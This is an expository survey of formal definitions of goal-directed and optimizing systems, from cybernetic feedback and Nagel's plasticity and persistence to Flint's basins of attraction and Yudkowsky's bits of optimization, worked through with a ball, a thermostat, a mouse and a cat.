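# Formal theories of goal-directed systems and their general properties

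## What a theory of goal-directed systems must do

A goal-directed system is one that people describe as pursuing a goal, or as steering events towards some outcomes rather than others. The usual examples are animals, firms, guided missiles and chess programs. Describing a system this way often helps people predict its behaviour. Someone who knows that a chess program plays for checkmate can expect it to beat a beginner, even without knowing its next move. Defining goal-directedness precisely is harder. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists, philosophers, economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have proposed definitions, and some have proved theorems about the systems that satisfy them.

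### Five test systems

A ball in a valley rolls down until friction stops it at the lowest point, and if someone nudges it up the slope, it rolls back. A bottle cap keeps the water in when the bottle falls over. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. A mouse smells cheese to one side and goes that way. A chess program compares many possible continuations, plays the move that scores best, and wins from a wide range of positions.

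Most people would say that the mouse has a goal and the cap doesn't, but they disagree about the rest. Each obvious criterion also counts something odd as goal-directed. If returning to an outcome after a disturbance is enough, the ball qualifies. *Defining optimization*, a researchers' wiki page, accepts this and counts any attractor (a state towards which a system settles) as an optimizer, but keeps the word "agent" for a more interesting class.

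Another natural criterion is that the outcome occurs far more often with the system than without it. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* offers the bottle cap as a counterexample, which Filan owes largely to Abram Demski. Without the cap the water would spill or evaporate, yet the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan did not find this fully convincing, because one could reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description, so he added his liver as a second counterexample. The liver is complicated, he would die and earn nothing without it, and it is hard to think of anything a liver could do that would raise his bank balance further. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

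One reader of Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, devoted to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap also stays on, but only while nobody unscrews it. On this view, what matters is the range of circumstances in which the outcome still occurs. A thermostat does worse by this measure than one might expect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers a thermostat whose output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it triggers more cooling as the room gets colder.

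### States, policies and utilities

A *state* is a full description of a system at one moment, and the *dynamics* are the rule, which may involve chance, that takes each state to the next. The ball's state is its position and velocity, and Newton's laws give the dynamics. These are enough to describe the ball's motion because we don't need to treat any part of it as a choice.

The mouse is the *agent*, which receives *observations* and chooses *actions*. The *environment* is everything else in the model that its actions can affect. The simplest version of the example comes from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The cheese is to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse observes which, then moves one step left or right. A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. With a single step, the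 history is only the observation, so "go towards the cheese with probability 0.8" is a complete policy.

A *utility function* U gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes more preferred. Let the cheese be worth +1 and missing it −1. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the policy makes each outcome:

E[U] = 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

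A mouse that never makes a mistake has an expected utility of 1, and one that moves at random has an expected utility of 0. Values of 10 and 0 would rank the two policies in the same order, because multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change which policy has the higher expected utility.

Longer tasks require a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, the mouse starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with the cheese at one end. The state consists of the mouse's square and the cheese's position, an action moves the mouse one square, and reaching the cheese brings a reward of 1. How the mouse reached its current square doesn't affect what happens next. MacDermott and colleagues also describe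 a mouse that knows neither its own square nor the cheese's and can only smell the direction of the cheese. The process is then *partially observable* (a POMDP), and the best action can depend on the whole history of actions and observations.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a policy is. An event of probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit, and entropy is the average surprise:

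H = −Σ p log₂ p

Given the observation of where the cheese is, a mouse that moves at random has an entropy of 1 bit, one that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8 has about 0.72 bits, and one that always approaches it has 0 bits. An onlooker who couldn't see the cheese would see the last mouse go left half the time and right half the time, so for that onlooker its moves would have an entropy of 1 bit.

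### The triviality problem

If a system counts as goal-directed whenever its policy maximises the expected value of some utility function, then every system is goal-directed. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history consistent with what the system does and 0 to every other history. The system's policy is optimal for this function because it obtains the maximum utility, 1, with certainty.

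The one-step mouse has four deterministic policies: approach the cheese, avoid it, always go left, and always go right. For the mouse that always goes left, the construction assigns 1 to the two histories in which it goes left and 0 to the two in which it goes right. On this function, always going left scores 1, approaching or avoiding the cheese scores ½, and always going right scores 0. Always going left is therefore uniquely optimal, and each of the other three policies is uniquely optimal for its own function. With k possible observations and m actions, there are mᵏ deterministic policies, each with a matching utility function. If the mouse errs one time in five, every history is consistent with its policy, so the function equals 1 everywhere and every policy is optimal.

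The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this older construction prominent in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates it with a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature has a utility of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does in each situation, where a "situation" is the entire history of the world so far. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that a single observed stretch of behaviour can be explained with less, by supposing that the agent ranks that history above all others. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds that Shah is broadly right but that the issue is more complex than he made it out to be. Its author later added a note that he was no longer confident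 in the two definitions his argument used.

The construction is empty because nobody can write down the utility function without first knowing how the system behaves, and writing it down adds nothing to that knowledge. The axioms of expected utility do not solve this problem. They give conditions under which an agent ranks options by their average utility, but they do not limit what can be assigned a utility.

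### Ways out

One remedy is to restrict the goals so that the mouse's utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese, with value a if it does and b if it does not. Approaching the cheese is then optimal when a > b, and avoiding it when b > a. A mouse that always goes left averages (a + b)/2, which is optimal only when a = b. The restriction therefore separates the two mice that respond to the cheese from the two that ignore it.

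It leaves a gap at a = b, where the goal favours no outcome and everything is optimal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises similar cases. If there is no cheese, every strategy is optimal for getting cheese, and a stone that wants cheese but cannot move does as well as it can. Without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero for any utility function the system cannot affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* grants that this may rule out the stone, but replies that much depends on what "affecting" a utility function means. A restriction can also exclude too much. If only goals about the final state counted, keeping a promise would not be a goal, because whether someone has kept a promise also depends on the past.

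The second remedy is to allow any utility function but penalize its complexity, as in a definition by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some utility function U and some prior beliefs, every policy that does at least as well takes at least g bits more to describe than U and the beliefs together. The policy does as well as itself, so g can be at most K(policy) − K(U), minus the bits needed to describe the beliefs. The trivial utility function can be computed from the policy and vice versa, so the two have nearly the same complexity, and g is about zero or below. To score highly, a policy needs a goal that is much shorter to describe than any policy that achieves it equally well. For example, checkmate takes far fewer bits to describe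 than a strong chess program.

Nobody can compute Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness in general. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that a 2023 version of the definition requires a maximum over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines (idealised general-purpose computers), and uses a uniform prior over reward functions instead.

The remaining possibility is to look at something besides fit. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* concedes that every object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour, but argues that what matters is whether modelling the object as a maximiser is a good idea. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one treats a system as a rational agent because doing so helps to predict it. Filan would instead look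 at how the system works internally. He regards gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a guess in the direction that raises a score, as an optimiser because he can see that each step improves the score a little. He thinks that, ideally, one could tell from a program's source code that it is an optimiser, without running it. When he later reviewed his own post, he knew of no definition that made this possible.

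A theory that solves the triviality problem still faces a second ambiguity. Levine points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a *world model*, which is information for predicting how the environment will respond to actions. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may like cheese and have a reversed sense of direction. Watching the mouse in the one-step world cannot distinguish these explanations. An experimenter would have to change the setup, for instance by adding a barrier, or examine the mouse's internal workings.

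### Definitions and theorems

This work has produced definitions of which systems count as goal-directed, or to what degree, and theorems and conjectures about what must be true of those systems. One such claim is that capable agents must contain a world model, and another is that most goals favour gaining power.

Critics usually object to a definition by giving a case it seems to misclassify, such as the cap or the liver, and a defender can either amend the definition or accept the classification. Such cases can't refute a theorem if its proof is sound, so critics instead dispute its assumptions and whether any real mouse or program meets them. The triviality problem affects both definitions and theorems. If every system maximises some utility function, then a theorem about all such maximisers applies to everything, including stones, and can establish very little. Interesting theorems need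 a further premise about the goals or the system, and most of the argument is about that premise.

### What researchers have wanted from a definition

Across philosophy, psychology and AI research, five demands on a definition recur.

1. *Restricted goals.* The possible goals must not include every utility function, for the reason just given.
2. *Explanation.* The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal should predict its behaviour, compared with an account of its mechanism.
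3. *Generalisation.* The system should adapt when its surroundings change. Psychologists draw this line between goal-directed behaviour, which is flexible and costly, and habit, which is cheap and automatic and goes wrong when circumstances change.
4. *Far-sightedness.* More goal-directed systems should take account of more distant consequences. This demand comes almost entirely from AI safety researchers, whose concern is with long-term plans; Dennett and the psychologists give it no special place.
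5. *Efficiency.* More goal-directed systems should reach their goals faster or with less waste. They need not be able to reach them in every case, since a weak chess player is still trying to win.

MacDermott and colleagues add more formal requirements for a numerical measure. Rescaling the utility function should not change the result, and the measure should be lowest for a policy that acts at random and highest for one that takes uniquely optimal actions.

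Some people think a definition should not have to match a survey of intuitions. They would first decide what the concept is for, such as making the arguments about dangerous AI work, and then see whether any definition serves that purpose. The demands also conflict when applied to the test systems. The chess program does well on explanation, foresight and efficiency, but many chess programs could not adapt if somebody changed how the knight moves. The ball rolls down from anywhere on the slopes, which is generalisation of a sort, but it will stay in a high valley even when there is a much deeper one over the ridge, and mechanics predicts its path at least as well as any goal could. The thermostat is the most awkward of the five. It generalises, because it holds its temperature through changes in the weather that a heater on a timer could not handle. But it does this with a sensor and a switch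 that anyone can understand, and for someone who understands them, the goal adds almost nothing to the prediction.

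## Purpose as feedback: the cybernetic theory

*Teleology* is the explanation of things by their ends or purposes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word to the philosopher Christian Wolff, who coined it in 1728. By the 1940s, teleology had a poor reputation among scientists, mainly because it seemed to require future ends to cause earlier events. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that science could keep the idea of purpose without backward causation. On their account, a purposeful machine steers by its present distance from the goal.

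Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

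### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to set aside an object's internal structure and study only its *output*, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its *input*, meaning any outside event that modifies it. They defined *behaviour* as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Because this definition covers almost everything, they divided behaviour into classes.

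Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and *passive* otherwise. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is passive too, since it only controls energy that stays in the air around it.

Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. Otherwise it is purposeless, or random. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they thought voluntary action made the concept of purpose unavoidable. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects only the purpose, and the movements follow without the person choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. They considered this a fact of physiology rather than a matter of interpretation.

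"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement doesn't work towards any final condition, so the paper classes it as "random", an odd label for something so orderly. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun fires just as well without a target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because pursuing the target is part of how it works.

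Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve *feedback*. By this word, Rosenblueth and colleagues meant *negative* feedback, in which the object's current error relative to the goal is used to correct its behaviour. Engineers also use it for positive feedback, in which an amplifier returns some of its output to its input with the same sign, adding to the signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it involved negative feedback. A frog's strike at a fly doesn't qualify, because it is over before a signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. An experimenter can test for feedback without examining the internal mechanism, by moving the target once the movement has started. A homing torpedo will turn to follow the target, while the frog will miss.

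Feedback behaviour is *predictive* if the object extrapolates the goal's path. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow is of higher order still. The senses limit what an animal can predict. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information.

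The essay mentions neither a thermostat nor a ball in a valley, but its criteria give a place to both.

| System | Active? | Purposeful? | Feedback? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | – | – | – |
| Clock | Yes | No | – | – |
| Frog striking at a fly | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Thermostat with its boiler and fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Homing torpedo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |
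| Cat chasing a running mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, first order |

The ball is passive under the first division, since its energy comes from gravity and from whoever pushed it. Whether the thermostat is active depends on what the term includes. With a boiler and a tank of fuel it is active, and the difference between the room's temperature and the set temperature controls the heat. The wall switch alone only controls energy that remains outside it, so by the essay's own criterion it is passive, like the soaring bird.

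Feedback can also defeat its own purpose. Suppose a machine steers towards a light, and at each step turns back by k times its current error e:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k) eₙ

With k = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With k = 2.5, the error becomes −15 and then 22.5, and the machine swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this overshoot without the equation and compared the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient sits normally, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

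### Directive correlation

The frog's strike is a difficult case for a theory that ties purpose to feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, but they had no precise account of movements that receive none once under way. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) supplied a definition that covers movements with and without such signals. His problem, as stated in a passage from the journal of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby (ashby.info, 1952), was how "blind, stupid" atoms can obey physics and still combine into activities that look purposeful.

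His answer was *directive correlation*, which has four parts.

1. At a time t₀, some variable takes a value. Sommerhoff called it the *coenetic variable*, meaning a common cause.
2. That value influences both a response R, by the organism, and a variable E in the environment.
3. R and E together bring about a result, the *focal condition*.
4. If the coenetic variable had taken any other value within some range, R and E would both have been different, but they would again have fitted together and brought about the same result.

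Take a cat and a mouse that is running across its path a metre away. The mouse's sideways velocity v is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres per second, and the cat's leap takes half a second. When the cat lands, the mouse will be at E = 0.5v, measured in metres from where it was at the start. The cat sees how fast the mouse is moving and leaps to R = 0.5v. The focal condition is that the cat lands within ten centimetres of the mouse:

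|R − E| ≤ 0.1

The cat has five possible landing places and the mouse has five possible positions, which makes 25 combinations. Only five end in a catch, and those are the five that occur. The leap matches the mouse's position because the mouse's velocity at t₀ determines both, not because either causes the other. A cat that always leapt at the mouse's present position would have R = 0 every time. It would catch the mouse only when it was stationary, and its leaps would not be directively correlated with the mouse's movements.

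The definition also gives a measure of degree, since the correlation can hold over a wider or narrower range of the coenetic variable. A cat that can cope with mice running at up to 2 metres per second is less well adapted than one that can cope with up to 4. If the mouse swerves while the cat is in mid-leap, the mouse's earlier velocity no longer determines where it will be, and the cat misses. In a longer chase the cat looks again after each swerve, so the same pattern repeats with a new coenetic variable each time. Real predators seem to do something like this. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (Martin et al., 2024) presents a model that combines short-term forecasts with feedback control. The model predicted both the fishes' interception paths and, trial by trial, whether they caught the prey. Forecasting helps because the prey moves while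 the fish's nervous system is processing what it sees.

Sommerhoff applied the same scheme to learning and evolution, where the common cause lies further back in time. Conant and Ashby, whose theorem about regulators and models is covered in a later section, equated the coenetic variable with the disturbances a regulator has to deal with.

### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Philosophers of science took up the project in the 1950s. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite emphasized *plasticity*, an animal's ability to reach the same goal under many conditions. He called the set of conditions under which it succeeds the *variancy*. People learn a behaviour's variancy from past cases, and can then predict that the animal will reach its goal even if they don't know which path it will take.

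Ernest Nagel's version, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), became the best known. He called it the *system-property* view, because it makes goal-directedness a property that a system has now, regardless of its history or its designer's intentions. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) summarises the two main conditions. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it can start from anywhere in the field and still head for its prey, and persistent because it changes course when the prey does. Neither condition mentions a goal or purpose, so Nagel could use them to explain teleological language in terms of ordinary causes, as he intended.

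But the ball also meets these conditions, since it returns to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and a pendulum meets them for the same reason. Nagel's *Teleology Revisited* (1979) answers this objection with a third condition, that the variables that bring about the outcome must be independent of one another. This means that, apart from the way the particular system is organised, any value of one variable could occur with any value of another.

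For a ball near the bottom of a round bowl of radius r, with mass m and a displacement x, the restoring force is approximately

F = −(mg/r) x

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The displacement fixes the force. A given ball in a given bowl cannot be two centimetres off centre and feel the force that belongs to one centimetre. So the force is not a separate response that happens to suit the disturbance, and the ball fails Nagel's test. The pendulum fails it for the same reason, with r as the length of the string.

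Now take a room that loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. To keep it at 20°C, the heater must supply on average

P = 100 × (20 − T)

watts, where T is the outside temperature. That is 1,000 watts when it is 10°C outside and 2,000 watts when it is freezing. No law of nature connects the weather to a heater's output. If the heater were on a timer it would go on giving 1,000 watts in the frost, and the room would settle at 10°C. The thermostat makes the two quantities match although they could have come apart, so Nagel's account admits it.

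It is less clear that the independence condition has a principled basis for separating the thermostat from the ball. While a thermostat is working, the temperature of its sensor fixes the state of the heater about as reliably as the ball's displacement fixes the force. Rewiring the thermostat can break this link, but reshaping the bowl can break the ball's link too, since a ball on an upturned bowl rolls away from the centre. Nagel's defender needs to explain why rewiring shows independence and reshaping doesn't. One possible answer is that the sensor and the heater are separate parts which still work when disconnected, whereas no part of the ball produces the restoring force. That seems right for the thermostat, but it makes the test depend on how a system divides into parts, which neither plasticity nor persistence required.

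The biologist Daniel McShea instead treats the ball and the falcon as similar cases. He has argued since 2012, later with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, that a goal-directed thing is guided by a larger physical structure surrounding it, which they call a *field*. The sound spreading out from a ship guides a homing torpedo, and a chemical gradient guides a bacterium towards food. A bacterium that strays is still inside the gradient, which can direct it back, so it is persistent. It can also start from many places in the gradient, so it is plastic. Because the field exists before the bacterium arrives anywhere, nothing in the future has to act on the present. Gravity surrounds the ball in much the same way, and as Tugby notes, Babcock has argued that goal-directedness occurs throughout the non-living world.

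This makes the ball a simple case instead of a counterexample, but it broadens the concept so much that mice and marbles differ only in degree. The thermostat fits less well because its target temperature is on a dial inside it, even though the room's air surrounds it.

### The cat at the empty mouse hole

In *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), Israel Scheffler argued against the cybernetic theories with the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mouse hole. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined a purpose as a relation to another object whose signals guide the behaviour, but here there is no mouse to send signals. Braithwaite could point to mice that cats have caught in the past, but that does not help with goals that are rarely or never reached. Lowell Nissen later complained that theories like Braithwaite's work by "trial and success". Similarly, the machine with k = 2.5 is surely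 steering for the light, although it never gets there.

Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could stop requiring success, but that something else would then have to determine what the goal is. Crouching by a hole is consistent with wanting either a mouse or a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals, and it can arise even when the behaviour succeeds. A thermostat that keeps the room at 20°C also keeps its own sensor at 20°C. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the sensor stays at 20°C while the room gets cold. By the test of persistence, the goal was always the temperature of the sensor, whatever the owner thought. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted results of this kind. Tugby reports that they remarked in a 1950 paper that a weapon could be organised so that it killed innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

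The lamp suggests an obvious repair, which is to consider what the cat would do rather than what it does. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase and catch it, and this is true even while the hole is empty. Andrew Woodfield discussed such a repair in 1976, and Tugby thinks it offers the system-property theory its best chance. Tugby's contribution is to show that the repair runs into the same difficulties that philosophers met when they tried to analyse *dispositions*, such as fragility, using "if... then" statements.

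C. B. Martin imagined a device, an "electro-fink", that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, even though no current would flow on contact. This is a counterexample to the definition that seems natural, that a wire is live if and only if current would flow when a conductor touched it. Tugby constructs the same case for the cat, in which the owner would offer it salmon whenever a mouse appeared, and the cat would forget about the mouse. The cat is still waiting for a mouse now, though it would not catch one. Nissen had already described a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how forbidding the lock looks.

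David Lewis repaired the analysis of dispositions by requiring that the object keep the relevant internal property while the process runs. Applied to the cat, this excludes the salmon, because the salmon changes what the cat wants. It does not exclude outside interference. Boron rods stop a chain reaction in a uranium pile without changing the uranium's disposition to react, and misleading shadows could make a hawk miss its prey without changing what it is after. The requirement also doesn't rule out false positives. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would provoke a bystander into tearing it apart. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it is not crouching there for cream.

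Adding the condition *if no obstacle intervened* doesn't help, because nobody can list all the possible obstacles, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the statement means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal for dispositions is more promising. It requires only that the outcome would follow in a suitable proportion of cases, so a rare piece of salmon wouldn't matter. But it wouldn't help with the cream, which the cat would pursue nearly every time.

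Tugby does not claim to have proved that every such analysis must fail, but he suggests that theorists of goals follow the philosophers who stopped trying to reduce dispositions to conditionals and accepted them as real *powers*. A power is by nature directed at an outcome, even if that outcome never occurs, just as salt is soluble even if it stays dry. Goal-directedness would then be a complex system's power to achieve an outcome in many ways and despite obstacles. On this view, the cat's goal is a mouse because its power is directed at catching one, and the conditionals are true because the cat has that power.

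This gives failed attempts a place in the theory, but an observer still has to work out from the cat's behaviour whether the power is directed at mice or cream, which was the original difficulty. Tugby also leaves open how plastic and persistent a power must be to count, and whether the account can cover impossible goals. Others have proposed that an internal representation fixes the goal, which seems plausible for the cat but much less so for simple machines. McShea can say that the animal's motivation is a larger structure that guides its movements, so the guiding field is present even when there is no mouse. He would then have to explain what makes that motivation a motivation for mice.

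Larry Wright's historical account, published in the 1970s, deals with the empty hole more directly. On Wright's view, an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and the animal does it *because* of that tendency. Cats crouch by holes because crouching there tends to produce mice, so the goal is a mouse rather than cream, whether or not this particular hole has a mouse in it. The ball has no goal because it doesn't roll downhill on account of where rolling tends to lead. Wright explained the functions of parts similarly. Hearts are there because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with the example of a leaking gas hose. The leak knocks out anyone who comes to repair it, so it is still there because of what it does, yet knocking people out is not its function. Wright's reliance on history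 also has a drawback that Nagel's account avoids. If an exact copy of a cat came together by accident, it would stalk mice as flexibly as any other cat, and Nagel would count it as goal-directed from the start. On Wright's account, it would have no goal until a history of success explained its stalking.

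## Optimizing systems: movement towards a small set of outcomes

Nagel wanted to define goal-directedness by a system's present properties, regardless of its history, and a similar idea has reappeared in AI research. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) argues that a program minimising a mathematical function and a team building a house are both physical systems that reach much the same result from many starting points, even if someone interferes along the way. Flint calls these *optimizing systems*. His definition includes the ball in the valley, which Nagel added a condition to exclude.

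### Flint's definition

The definition begins with a *configuration space*, which contains every possible arrangement of the whole system. In the house example, the system includes the builders and their food as well as the bricks. The *basin of attraction* is the set of configurations from which the system tends to move to the *target set*, which must be much smaller than the basin. A *perturbation* is an interference that shifts the system to another configuration partway through, as when someone knocks down a wall at night and the builders put it back the next day. An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in its basin to the target set, despite at least some kinds of perturbation.

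Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in a review of the essay that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A perturbation puts the system in a different configuration, and if that configuration is still in the basin, the system will move to the target from there anyway. Without the clause, the definition is close to the standard notion of an attractor, as Flint acknowledges.

His main example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising

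f(x) = (x² − 2)²

The program starts with an estimate x, works out the slope of f at that point, and takes a small step downhill:

x → x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If the estimate starts at 1, the first step raises it to 1.004, and later steps gradually raise it to 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step lowers it to 2.916, and later steps bring it back down to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

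The basin for the code Flint gives is smaller than he takes it to be, which is every number the computer can represent. An estimate of exactly 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. An estimate of −3 leads to −1.41421, the other square root, and an estimate of 30 jumps to about −78 and then grows without limit. Every starting estimate above 0 and below about 15.8 works. This doesn't harm the definition, since Flint says that all basins have an edge, but it shows that the edge can be hard to find even in a program of a few lines.

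A tree is an optimizing system too. Flint imagines sealing one inside a cube of air and soil, 100 metres on each side. Whether the cube starts with a seed, a sapling or a stump, its contents tend towards a full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the target set includes many full-grown shapes. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

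Flint also excludes a satellite in orbit, because a satellite pushed off course follows a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. This verdict depends on the target and the timescale. Air resistance eventually brings a low satellite down, so it resembles the ball if the target is "wreckage on the ground". A satellite with thrusters that correct its course is an optimizing system for its orbit, and air resistance is one of the perturbations.

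### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint classifies optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball rolling down a slope still reaches the bottom if someone changes its position or speed, but not if someone turns it into a cube. Flint considers the system more robust with a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier built across the slope. But the robot also adds weaknesses. Flipping a single bit in its memory could disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. Calling the system with the robot more robust overall requires some way of weighing barriers against flipped bits, which Flint doesn't provide.

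*Duality* is the degree to which a system can be divided into an engine that optimizes and an object that is optimized. A robot and the vase it moves are easy to divide this way, but a tree is not. Natural selection doesn't count as the tree's engine because it is not inside the cube. The tree's DNA is inside, but it does nothing without the cells around it, and damaging the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree's growth. Flint therefore thinks the question "is this part an optimizer?" often has no answer. He replies to Filan's liver example in the same way. A person earning money in an economy is an optimizing system that needs a liver, but Flint compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

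*Retargetability* depends on how small a change would give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Reversing one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball ends up. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells. A version of retargetability also appears in the theorems on power-seeking, covered in a later section.

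### Counting optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) had already proposed a number for how much optimization an outcome shows. It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure, meaning a rule for how much weight each outcome carries. Then

bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as preferred as the actual one)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a process that achieves the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes. The share of outcomes at least that good is 2/8, so the score is 2 bits.

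Suppose the valley is a row of 16 equally weighted cells, with the lowest point in cell 8, and that lower cells are preferred. A ball that ends in cell 8 has reached the best of 16 outcomes, which gives

−log₂ (1/16) = 4 bits

If we draw the grid with 32 cells, the same ball scores 5 bits. The score rises by one bit because the finer grid splits the old cell into two halves, and the ordering ranks one above the other. If it ranked them equally, the share would be 2/32 and the score would still be 4 bits.

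The weights affect the score even more than the grid does. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses using a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. If a robot stands beside a smooth valley, gravity takes the ball to cell 8 by default, so cell 8 has a probability of 1 and the outcome scores 0 bits. The same motion can therefore score 4, 5 or 0 bits. Speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still useful, but a number of bits means little until someone specifies the measure.

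The measure does not capture robustness, because the formula applies to the outcome that occurred, and robustness depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if there is a barrier between cells 12 and 13 and no robot, a ball that starts in any of cells 1 to 12 still reaches the bottom, but one that starts further right comes to rest against the barrier in cell 13. If both slopes are equally steep, 11 of the 16 cells are at least as low as cell 13, so that outcome scores only 0.54 bits. With the robot, the ball reaches the bottom from all 16 cells. But in a single run from cell 5, the ball scores 4 bits with or without the robot. One could average the bits over many starting points and obstacles, but would then need to decide how much weight to give each.

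The triviality problem also arises here. If a coin lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 tosses, we can imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that describing what the mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the total description of what happens, including the description of the mind. For the coin it doesn't, because specifying the desired sequence takes about 30 bits, which is as many as it saves.

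Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised other objections. One compared the measure to *p*-values, which also give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Another reader objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts, so a slow search through every possibility gets the highest score. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that effort is a separate quantity. How hard a problem is depends on who is searching, since one mind can solve with a short program what another finds difficult.

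### Selection and control

Abram Demski thinks that a measure of this kind conflates two different things, which he calls *selection* and *control* (*Selection vs Control*, 2019). A selection process can generate any candidate from a space of possibilities, evaluate it, and try again, and only the final choice counts. Many optimization algorithms work this way, as does natural selection. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and each adjustment changes what it can do next.

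For a selection process, the space of possibilities and the scoring rule are given, so it is fairly clear what to compare the result with. A missile takes only one of its possible paths, so before calling its target small, someone has to decide which other paths it might have taken and compare the actual path with those. The ball's score also depends on which alternatives are chosen, which is why it could be 4 bits or 0.

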